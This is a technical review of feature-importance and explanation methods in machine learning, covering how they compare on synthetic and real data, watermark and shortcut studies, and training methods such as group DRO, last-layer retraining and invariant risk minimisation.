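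Raskutti and colleagues compared many of these methods on data from ten known mechanisms. Six of the 18 features in every data set had a designed role, and the other twelve were independent noise. They generated seven data sets for each mechanism at each of three sample sizes (50, 500 and 5,000). For each method, they calculated the share of its total importance that went to features that were irrelevant under a given definition.

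Most of the methods meant to measure importance in the data failed when features interacted. The target depended on products of pairs of features in one mechanism and on a version of the exclusive-or in another. Correlation and the Lasso missed these features because they measure linear relationships. LOCO can detect interactions in principle, but its boosted trees did not learn them well enough. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, since none was useful without its partner. It had done better in Zheng and Raskutti's simulations, probably because most of the interacting features there were correlated and so had some predictive value on their own.

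Permutation importance and integrated gradients found the interacting features, but the comparison favoured them. The team applied both methods to the true function, so neither had to learn the interactions from data. The same advantage probably explains why partial dependence, which averages a model's output while holding one feature at a fixed value, also succeeded. According to the paper's analysis, this average should be flat for a product of two independent features with mean zero. In a finite sample it is slightly uneven, but the noise features score exactly zero because the true function ignores them, so even a tiny sampling error counts as a correct detection.

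In the mediated chains, each feature was a noisy version of the one before, and only the last entered the formula for the target. SAGE did worst here because it credited the earlier features for their contributions when the last was missing, whereas MinShap gave them no credit. This counts against SAGE if the goal is to find the features a model needs, but the earlier features do affect the target through the last one.

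The results are harder to interpret for the redundant pairs, each of which consisted of a feature x₁ and a noisy copy x₂ = x₁ + δ × noise. The target depended on 3(x₁ + x₂)/2. Permutation importance and integrated gradients gave both features high scores, which is correct as a measure of the model's reliance on them. LOCO scored both no higher than pure noise features.

Raskutti and colleagues classify the copy as irrelevant given the original, but this is only approximately true, because the copy's own noise enters the formula for the target. Removing the copy raises the lowest possible squared error by 2.25δ², and removing the original raises it by slightly less, 2.25δ²/(1 + δ²). The two therefore have almost the same predictive relevance, and LOCO's low scores for both are close to correct. Changing the copy also changes the target under the formula, although Raskutti and colleagues classify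 the copy as causally irrelevant.

In another mechanism, each feature in the formula had a nearly identical copy that was not in the formula. Knockoffs distinguished the originals from the irrelevant copies, especially in larger samples. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, because each original added little information beyond its copy and taking the minimum of several noisy estimates pushed its score down to zero. MinShap also gave zero to all 300 molecular measurements in the tumour data from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Half of these measurements had a correlation of at least 0.72 with at least one other measurement.

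### Three sources of error

An importance score from one trained model can differ from the true importance for several reasons. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, treat such scores as statistical estimates of a property of the data-generating process. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) builds on their work and splits the error into three parts:

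estimate − truth = (average score over trained models − truth) + (this model's score − that average) + (estimate − this model's score).

The terms on the right are the bias of the training method, the variation due to training, and the sampling error from scoring a model on a limited number of records. Repeatedly shuffling a feature in one model, or scoring that model on more records, reduces only the sampling error.

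If x₁ and x₂ are perfect copies, a training method might put all the weight on x₁ in half of its runs and on x₂ in the rest. The permutation importance of x₁ is then either 2 or 0. With a million test records, an interval based on one model would be extremely narrow around one of these values, and would not reflect the possibility that another training run would produce the other.

Molnar and colleagues include the variation due to training by retraining the model on different samples and computing an interval from the spread of the scores. With 15 models, the result for the copies would be about 1 ± 0.6. This result describes the average model that the training method produces. The samples usually overlap because they come from the same data set, so the scores are not independent and a simple interval is still too narrow.

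Retraining does not reveal bias, because every model shares it. In the main example, suppose a penalty on large weights leads to the model f(x) = 0.5x₁. The permutation importance of X₁ is then 1 instead of 2, and training a thousand such models would only make the estimate of this wrong value more precise.

### Choosing a method

Ewald and colleagues recommend starting with the question to be answered, because no score can reveal more than one kind of association. They cite a survey in which practitioners chose explanation methods mainly for superficial reasons, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition.

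To find out whether a feature is informative by itself (marginally relevant), an analyst can measure its correlation or mutual information with the target directly. Permutation importance reliably indicates marginal relevance only under restrictive conditions. Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero score implies marginal relevance if the feature is independent of the other features among records with the same target value. Correlated medical measurements rarely meet this condition.

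LOCO and Williamson and colleagues' method measure how much accuracy a feature adds to the others, while conditional permutation, knockoffs and the GCM can provide evidence that it adds something. *xplainfi* notes that what a feature adds to the others is much harder to estimate than its marginal association with the target. LOCO requires accurate models of the target, knockoffs require an accurate model of the features, and the GCM requires fairly accurate models of both. The best choice therefore depends partly on what the analyst can model well. For example, knockoffs may suit a geneticist who knows the distribution of genetic variants well but has little idea how they affect a disease.

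Conditioning on fewer features makes the problem easier. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a feature adds about the model's output, beyond what the few features most strongly correlated with it provide. A feature that the model ignores can therefore score zero even if it would improve predictions of the target. The method did best in tests with artificial near-duplicates, and its results on real data were mixed.

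## Tests of explanations against known answers

On real data, nobody knows for certain which features are relevant, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has found them. Researchers therefore test explanations on data they have built or altered. They write a formula that produces the target, or add a signal to real images, then train a model and check whether its explanation matches the features they made relevant.

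The known answer can be which features matter in the data or which features the model uses. Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph. Both parts predicted the class, but the networks relied only on the digit. An explanation that highlighted only the digit would be correct about the networks, but a test that counted the photograph as part of the right answer would penalise it for leaving the photograph out.

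### Deletion tests

Most tests of faithfulness check an explanation against the model's behaviour. A deletion test, for example, replaces the explanation's highest-scoring features with their averages, and the explanation does well if the model's output or accuracy then changes greatly.

This tests which features the model relies on, because the same fixed model processes every altered input. Suppose that Y = X₁ and a badly trained model computes f(x) = x₃, where X₃ is unrelated to Y. An explanation that credits only x₃ gets the best possible score, since deleting x₃ makes the output constant, while one that names x₁, the only feature relevant to Y, gets the worst. Measuring the loss of accuracy takes the target into account, but a suppressor also passes that test.

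ROAR deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and then retrains the model, so like LOCO it measures what the remaining features can predict. If two features are identical and the original model uses only one of them, an explanation that correctly names that feature appears to fail, because the retrained model can use the other.

Even when the formula is known, researchers can disagree about the right explanation. OpenXAI, a public benchmark, treats the weights of a logistic regression as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, object that these weights are the same for every input. For example, the weights of f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ always rank x₁ first. But if both features average zero, the output at (0, 3) comes entirely from x₂, and Shapley values assign zero to x₁. Both descriptions are correct, but a benchmark that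 accepts only the weights favours LIME and gradients, which estimate weights, over SHAP.

### Testing the quality scores

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested six quality scores by damaging explanations on purpose. They expressed each explanation as a set of curves that show how the output depends on each feature. They added noise to the curves, or shuffled the heights of each curve so that, for example, the effect of being 80 might be listed under age 30. A good quality score should rate the original as better than the damaged version. The table shows how often each score did so, for four explanation methods and four types of model on 13 real data sets. The average also includes two stronger levels of noise.

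| Quality score | Mild noise | Shuffled curves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

Faithfulness correlation is a deletion test that removes random groups of features and checks whether removing groups with higher total scores changes the output more. Infidelity instead makes small random changes to the input. It usually gave the shuffled curves better scores, probably because shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and noise tends to make explanations more concentrated. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often report them next to scores that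 are.

Max-sensitivity did well even though it measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Noise makes the curves jagged, so it also makes the explanation less stable. But the experiment did not include an explanation that gives every input the same scores, which would be perfectly stable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) offers its stability index as a complement to tests of correctness, and such an explanation would also score perfectly on that index.

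Selbæk and Hammer's own proposal, "rebuilt predictions", adds up the heights of the curves to predict the model's output for new cases, and measures the share of the output's variance that the sum reproduces. On average, SHAP reproduced 80%, partial dependence 70% and LIME 54%. Rescaling LIME's curves raised its figure to 76%, so its low score was largely due to effects that were too small. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, partial dependence curves give the best possible additive summary. In simulations with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence.

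An explanation can do well on this test and still credit a feature the model ignores. In the earlier example, f(x) = x₁, the unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The curves from observational Shapley values add up to 0.595x₁ + 0.45x₂, which reproduces 96% of the variance. On the real data, an interventional and a conditional version of SHAP for trees scored within 0.001 of each other. A correct explanation of the exclusive-or also fails the test, because the partial dependence curves of both inputs are flat and reproduce none of the variance.

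### The horse and the watermark

In the best-known success of feature attribution, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses well. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score backwards, dividing it at each step among the values that contributed to it. For many horse pictures, most of the score went to a photographer's watermark in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the data set had this watermark, which made it a shortcut for recognising horses.

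The watermark case, which researchers often cite as evidence that attribution methods reveal what a model has learned, isn't enough to establish this by itself. A watermark is bright and has sharp edges, and an attribution method might highlight it for that reason alone.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested their classifier by editing images. When they removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These results establish that the classifier relied on the watermark, but it is less clear whether the heat map would have looked any different if the classifier had not.

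### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested explanation methods with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so guessing from the watermark alone would be right 80% of the time. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and applied five explanation methods to them: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two variants of LRP.

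They explained the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each picture, they divided the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means the area's pixels got, on average, twice the importance of the picture's average pixel. The table gives the ratios for integrated gradients.

| Watermarks in training | AUC on similar pictures | AUC on half-and-half pictures | Ratio with watermark | Ratio without watermark |
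|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 is strong evidence that the first group of networks relied on the watermark as a shortcut. Yet the first group's ratio was only slightly higher than the second group's, for which the watermark had been useless. The watermark was rated most important for the networks trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which does not use a network, had ratios of about 1.7 with the watermark and 1.1 without it.

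Across all three groups, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Between the first two groups, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The difference between these two groups was consistent across methods and far too large to be due to chance, but a user normally has only one model and so has nothing to compare a ratio of 1.8 with.

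The 2% to 3% figure somewhat understates the effect of training, because half of the test pictures in that calculation had no watermark. The published means and standard errors imply that, among pictures with a watermark, training explained a larger but still small share of the variation, about 11% for integrated gradients and 19% for one variant of LRP.

The test compares the ratios with an answer about the training data, so an explanation that is wrong by this standard may still be right about the model. For example, watermarks lowered the third group's AUC from 0.90 to 0.87, or to 0.85 when they were mostly on dogs, so they did affect the output of these networks, which had never learned to ignore them. The second group supports the critics more clearly, since its accuracy was almost the same with and without watermarks.

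Even there, using absolute values complicates the result. If two pixels of the watermark contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to the output, their net effect is zero, but their absolute scores add up to 1. A network that had learned to cancel the watermark could therefore have a high ratio. Absolute values also hide whether the watermark pushed the prediction towards "dog", information that might have separated the first group from the second.

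### Brightness and edges

The arithmetic of the methods explains part of the effect. In a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's weight by the difference between its value and a baseline. The baseline here was zero, which normally means black. If two pixels both have a weight of 0.1, a bright one with a value of 0.9 scores 0.09, and a dark one with a value of 0.1 scores 0.01.

Clark and colleagues checked this by reversing the encoding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate. But adding a watermark now lowered the ratio in all three groups for Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, and in the first two groups for integrated gradients. The ratio still rose for deconvolution and the other variant of LRP, which suggests that these methods respond more to edges than to brightness.

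The team found a similar pattern with the brightness of whole images. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, in which each pixel had separate values for hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the data, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, no matter how the team had trained the network. Dark and bright pictures were equally informative, so the difference cannot be due to how informative they were.

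Only deconvolution behaved as a method that tracks informativeness should. It gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright pictures, and only when brightness had been informative in training. But it did not separate the groups in the watermark study, so this result doesn't show that it reliably detects shortcuts.

The team tested only small convolutional networks of one standard design and used the methods' default settings. Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. The study did not include LIME or methods that delete parts of the image, and it did not measure how much importance the animals themselves received. It is good evidence that these five methods, used this way on such networks, don't reveal whether a highlighted object was informative in training. The results could differ for larger or different networks.

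### Shortcuts the user does not know about

A user who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. An explanation would be more useful if it could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts such as a tag or a blurred background to training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on these artefacts. They then compared explanations of these models with those of models trained on clean images. They tested feature attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

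None of these types of explanation was effective when the user did not know which artefact to look for. Blur was especially hard to find. It is a relationship between neighbouring pixels, so it has no distinct shape that a heat map could highlight, as a tag does. Feature attributions also produced false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't. One possible reason, suggested by Clark and colleagues' results for the half-and-half networks, is that a conspicuous object may get a high score with almost any model.

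### The direction and strength of effects

Outside image recognition, researchers often use explanations to draw conclusions about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about relationships in the data. The share was 16.1% in leading journals. Rawal and colleagues searched 1,151 papers from other sciences and found 56 that used explanations to propose scientific hypotheses, 39 of them with SHAP.

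Wang and colleagues simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 records each to find out how often such conclusions would be right. The formulas contained linear terms, squares and interactions, and the correlations between features ranged from weak to strong. For each data set, they trained many types of model, kept the best one and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

They tested conclusions about direction and strength. To test direction, they changed one feature and checked whether its explanation score moved the same way as the outcome in the true formula. To test strength, they measured the rank correlation between the features' importance in the trained model and in the true formula.

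Both methods did well on average, and SHAP was better than LIME at recovering direction, but the results were much worse on some data sets. In the worst cases, the rank correlation for SHAP fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. A researcher with one real data set has no direct way of knowing whether the methods do badly on it.

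The team then looked for the causes:

- **Accuracy.** They trained models of varying quality on each data set. An increase of five percentage points in accuracy went with an increase of about 0.10 in the share of directions that SHAP got right.
- **Correlation.** Of the properties of the data, correlation between features did the most harm. Squares and interactions had smaller effects.
- **Model multiplicity.** Ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of one another could rank features very differently. In one data set with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh.

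Averaging the explanations of the ten models improved SHAP's directions a little, but some data sets still had poor results.

Disagreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings was a better warning sign. The more the rankings agreed with each other, the more closely they tended to match the true formula, with a correlation of 0.79. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for this purpose, with a correlation of 0.09. These simulations built the target from the recorded features, so they did not test cases like the unrecorded engine fault, where every good model makes the same mistake.

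Wang and colleagues conclude that high model accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to match the data. The experiments support the claim that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is too strong. A model that always output one tenth of the true formula's value would predict badly, and an explanation of it would still rank every feature correctly.

The test of strength is also more lenient than it looks, because it applies the same explanation method to the trained model and to the true formula, so any bias common to both explanations cancels out. For example, a method that ignored the model and ranked the features alphabetically would score 1. The low scores therefore come from differences between the model and the formula, or from noise in the explanations. They do not show whether SHAP measures the kind of importance a business researcher needs.

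The test of direction detects errors in the explanation method itself. Suppose that the true formula is x₁x₂, the features are independent, and X₂ averages 3. When x₂ = −1, raising x₁ lowers the outcome. But the interventional Shapley value of x₁ is ½(x₁ − μ₁)(3 + x₂), where μ₁ is the average of X₁, so it rises with x₁. A researcher would therefore get the wrong direction even from a perfect model.

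### Hidden and irrelevant features

*Rule of Thumb* also introduces an explanation method of the same name. It fits a simple formula, with one term for each feature, to predict the model's output. During fitting, it hides features at random so that each term is useful whichever other features are known. The method uses only the model's outputs for real records and never gives the model an altered input.

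Rawal and colleagues tested their method against two known answers, the first of which was about the data. They transformed the features in a set of medical records so that age was uncorrelated with diabetes, then trained a logistic regression. Their method gave age almost no importance. SHAP and LIME gave it some, which Rawal and colleagues count as an error.

SHAP and LIME may have correctly reported that the model relied on age, just as they report reliance on a suppressor. The transformation removes information about age by mixing features. For example, if glucose and age are on a common scale and have a correlation of 0.3, then glucose − 0.3 × age is uncorrelated with age. A model that uses this quantity needs the patient's age to compute it.

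The second known answer was about the model. The team rebuilt deceptive models of the kind that Taufiq and colleagues describe, which rely on race or sex for real records but on harmless features for unrealistic ones. In all ten experiments, the new method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of its explanations, and in six experiments it did so in every explanation. SHAP and LIME ranked it first in at most 5% of explanations in all but one experiment.

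The new method had an advantage here because it never uses unrealistic inputs. Most of the harmless features were also artificial columns added to the data, so they were probably poor proxies for race or sex. When features are correlated, the method can assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, if the model is f(x) = x₁, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, and the method hides each feature half of the time, the best formula has weights of 0.75 for x₁ and 0.56 for x₂. The method measures how well each feature predicts the model's output, which is useful to an auditor who can't query the model but is different from how much the model relies on that feature.

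### Whether synthetic tests mislead

A planted signal may be easier to find than a real one, since artificial lesions in brain scans often stand out from the tissue around them. Clark and colleagues warn that an attribution method that only highlights conspicuous areas could do well on such scans, and they call for tests in which the signal blends into the background. The same doubt applies to many successes on real images, because real tumours and lesions are often conspicuous too.

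The failure rate also depends on the researchers' choices. A third of Wang and colleagues' data sets had the highest level of correlation because the team gave each level equal weight. Real business data may be more or less correlated, so the share of simulated data sets with poor explanations is not an estimate of the share of published conclusions that are wrong.

Real data do not come with a complete record of which features matter. People can mark the parts of an input that they consider important, but a model may use something else. In a test on Indian court cases, Rawal and colleagues compared explanations of a language model's predictions with passages that law students had marked as important to the judgment. Their method had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME. They point out that these scores measure agreement with the students, and that an explanation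 that agrees more is not necessarily better.

Failures in synthetic tests are also stronger evidence than successes. A method that finds a bright artificial lesion may miss a faint real one, so its success is weak evidence that it will work on other data. But a single well-designed counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a high score generally means a feature was informative in training. The watermark study is a fairly realistic counterexample, because it used real photographs and a kind of artefact that occurs in real collections. It can't establish how often users of these methods reach the wrong conclusion in practice.

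## Training a model to rely on the relevant features

Several training methods are meant to make a model rely on relevant features instead of shortcuts. Most of them require someone to specify which features are relevant, because the training data often isn't enough to determine this.

### Penalties on explanations

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty on the model's gradients to the loss. The analyst first makes a mask A, in which Aₙd is 1 if input d should not matter for example n and 0 otherwise. The network then minimises

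−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [Aₙd · ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙd]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here pₙₖ is the predicted probability that example n belongs to class k, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the θᵢ are the network's weights. The first term is the ordinary log loss and the last is a ridge penalty. The middle term is large when a small change to a masked input would change the predicted probabilities. Ross and colleagues don't reward large gradients for the relevant inputs, because a good model can have small gradients when its predictions are confident.

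One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The digit determined the shade of the square in the training images, but the shade was random in the test images. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. With a mask over the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the network's accuracy on digits without squares.

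The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to tune. Analysts usually choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it will score best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size.

One proposed method, for analysts who don't know what to mask, trains a series of models. After training each model, it masks the inputs with the largest gradients and trains another. On the digits, the second model ignored the squares well enough to match the accuracy on ordinary images. An expert still has to decide which model in the series relies on the right inputs.

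Some later methods also do without a mask. According to *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), SGT hides the parts of an input with low gradients and trains the model to keep its prediction the same. If the model already relies on a watermark, the watermark stays visible, so SGT is unlikely to shift the model to other features. SGDrop instead hides the parts with the highest gradients, which encourages the model to use other parts.

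### Better explanations without better models

A penalty can lower a feature's gradient without reducing the model's reliance on it. Suppose a shortcut x₂ is always −1 or 1, and a model's log odds for the first class are 5x₂. The slope is 5, and the penalty in the formula above is about 24 per example before multiplying by λ₁. Now replace the log odds with 5·tanh(5x₂), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off near −1 and 1. The predictions for real examples are almost identical, so shuffling x₂ would harm both models about equally, but the slope at these points falls to about 0.005 and the penalty to about 0.00002.

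Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how often explanations and behaviour change together. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background associated with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They compared penalties on attributions outside the garment with a simpler method that also trains the network on images of the garment alone.

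The attribution penalties increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the garment alone raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less.

The team also measured reliance more directly by showing the networks only the garment or only the shortcut. Training on the garment alone produced the clearest shift towards the garment when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. This training worked less well for the colour cast, because the cast also covers the garment and remains when the background is removed.

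These gains may be overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength based on accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, which a user with only biased data couldn't do. The digit experiment shows that a penalty can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but an improved explanation isn't evidence that it has. To find out, the analyst has to test the model on inputs where the shortcut is absent or misleading.

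### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach uses the model's errors instead of its explanations. It divides the training examples into groups by class and by the value of the shortcut. The standard test is Waterbirds, a data set with 4,795 training photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. A model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on such data, but always wrong about waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group.

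Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a network to minimise the highest average loss in any group:

minimise over θ: max_g E[L(Y, f_θ(X)) ∣ group g].

Their algorithm, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), gives each group a weight. At each step it takes a training example, increases the weight of the example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. It then scales the network's update by that group's weight, so groups with high losses come to have more influence on training. The method needs group labels for training but not for making predictions.

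Group DRO can fail with large networks because they can memorise every training example. The training loss is then almost zero in all groups, which leaves group DRO nothing to correct, even if the network does badly on new examples from a small group. On CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorisation, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

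With the best settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% with ordinary training to 91.4% with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Some loss is expected because the average gives most weight to photographs in which the background matches the bird.

A simpler method, which samples every group equally often, reached 88.0% on Waterbirds. But on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it reached only 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

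Group DRO protects only against changes in how common the groups are, but the examples within a group can change too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of PDE, another method for this problem, fell by about 34.7% on CelebA when the make-up of the smallest group changed.

### Retraining the last layer

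Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a method that takes much less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer, which combines the network's internal values into a prediction. They keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression.

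The table gives results for Waterbirds. The two figures for ordinary training differ because the teams trained their networks differently. JTT (Just Train Twice) gives more weight to training examples that a first model got wrong.

| Method | Worst group | Average | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 97.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | Sagawa and colleagues |
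| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| JTT | 86.7% | 93.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

Retraining the last layer can't teach the network to recognise birds, so the earlier layers must already have extracted the information needed to do so. To check this, the team replaced the backgrounds in the photographs with plain grey. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary photographs reached 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained only on photographs in which the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on the ordinary photographs and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained on birds without backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5%.

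These networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's output was roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a waterbird on a grey background scores 2 for "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network is wrong. Halving the weight of the background raises the total to 0.5, which corrects the prediction without changing how the network recognises birds.

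The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. But the team got similar results without that training, on images like those Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the simple half matched the class in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify images by the complex half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the match was perfect, this still worked well if the complex half was a digit or a piece of clothing, but less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. A shortcut can therefore prevent a network from learning another pattern well, but a network with poor accuracy may still have learned that pattern well.

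Retraining the last layer also has limits when the earlier layers favour one kind of information. Standard ImageNet networks classify objects more by texture than by shape. On images where texture and shape conflicted, retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on images without the usual textures raised that share to 81.4%.

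Some researchers found that retraining the last layer helped even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested and rejected an explanation based on the geometry of the network's internal values. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the retraining data had the same group balance as the original data, and large improvements when the retraining data were better balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balanced data, and a small balanced set is enough to retrain only the last layer.

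### Invariance across environments

If the data come from several environments, such as hospitals, an analyst can look for relationships that are the same in all of them. Suppose that Y = X₁ + e, where X₁ and e are independent with variance 1, and that X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ has a slope of 1 in both hospitals, but the best prediction from X₂ has a slope of 2/3 in the first and 1/3 in the second. The best linear model that uses both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.5 in the first hospital and 0.2 in the second. Of these three models, only the one that uses X₁ alone has the same best weights in both hospitals, and X₁ is also the cause of Y.

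Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to neural networks. It looks for internal values Φ(x) for which the same last layer β is optimal in every environment. The practical version minimises

(1/E) Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β Rₑ(Φ, β)‖²],

where E is the number of environments and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The penalty is zero when no small change to β would reduce the loss in any single environment.

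*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) soon identified serious theoretical problems with IRM. It analyses data in which some features have a stable relationship to the class and others have a relationship that changes between environments. With linear models and unlimited data, IRM finds the right solution if there are more environments than changing features. Otherwise it relies on the changing features. A study may include only a few hospitals, while an image can contain thousands of patterns that vary between hospitals. For nonlinear models, the paper proves that a network can almost perfectly satisfy IRM's training objective and still have nearly zero accuracy where the changing relationships are reversed.

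Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the invariant relationship even in very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training. This version is also very sensitive to sampling error.

Experiments have been discouraging too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods meant to help models work in new environments on seven data sets, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them. For text, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study in which IRM did little to improve a model's judgments of whether one sentence follows from another.

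Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, still defends its underlying principle. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he argues that invariance recovers the mechanism that generates the target, and that predictions based on this mechanism remain good in new environments. IRM's failures don't refute this argument, since they concern whether a practical algorithm can find the invariant relationship with a limited number of environments, but anyone who wants to apply the principle needs such an algorithm.

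### Telling a model which feature is causal

One could also tell the model which feature to use, rather than change the loss or the data. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) tested this with sequences of 20 integers. The label of each sequence depended either on whether the number m appeared more often than n or on whether r appeared more often than d. The first integer was a code for the four numbers to count, and the second indicated which comparison determined the label. An explanation listed the code and the four numbers.

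RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was about 62% accurate without explanations. When the system could look up explanations of similar training examples, accuracy rose above 98%. Using ten times as many training examples without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%.

Hase and Bansal then tested whether explanations could make the model rely on the causal comparison instead of the other one. The two comparisons always agreed in one version of the training data and agreed half of the time in another. The explanation contained either all four numbers or only the two that determined the label. For both versions, the comparisons agreed half of the time in the test data.

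The model's accuracy was above 99% when it received all four numbers and the comparisons were uncorrelated in training. In the other three conditions it was about 75%, the same as that of a model that predicts 1 whenever either comparison holds. Naming the two causal numbers didn't help the model choose, even when the comparisons were uncorrelated.

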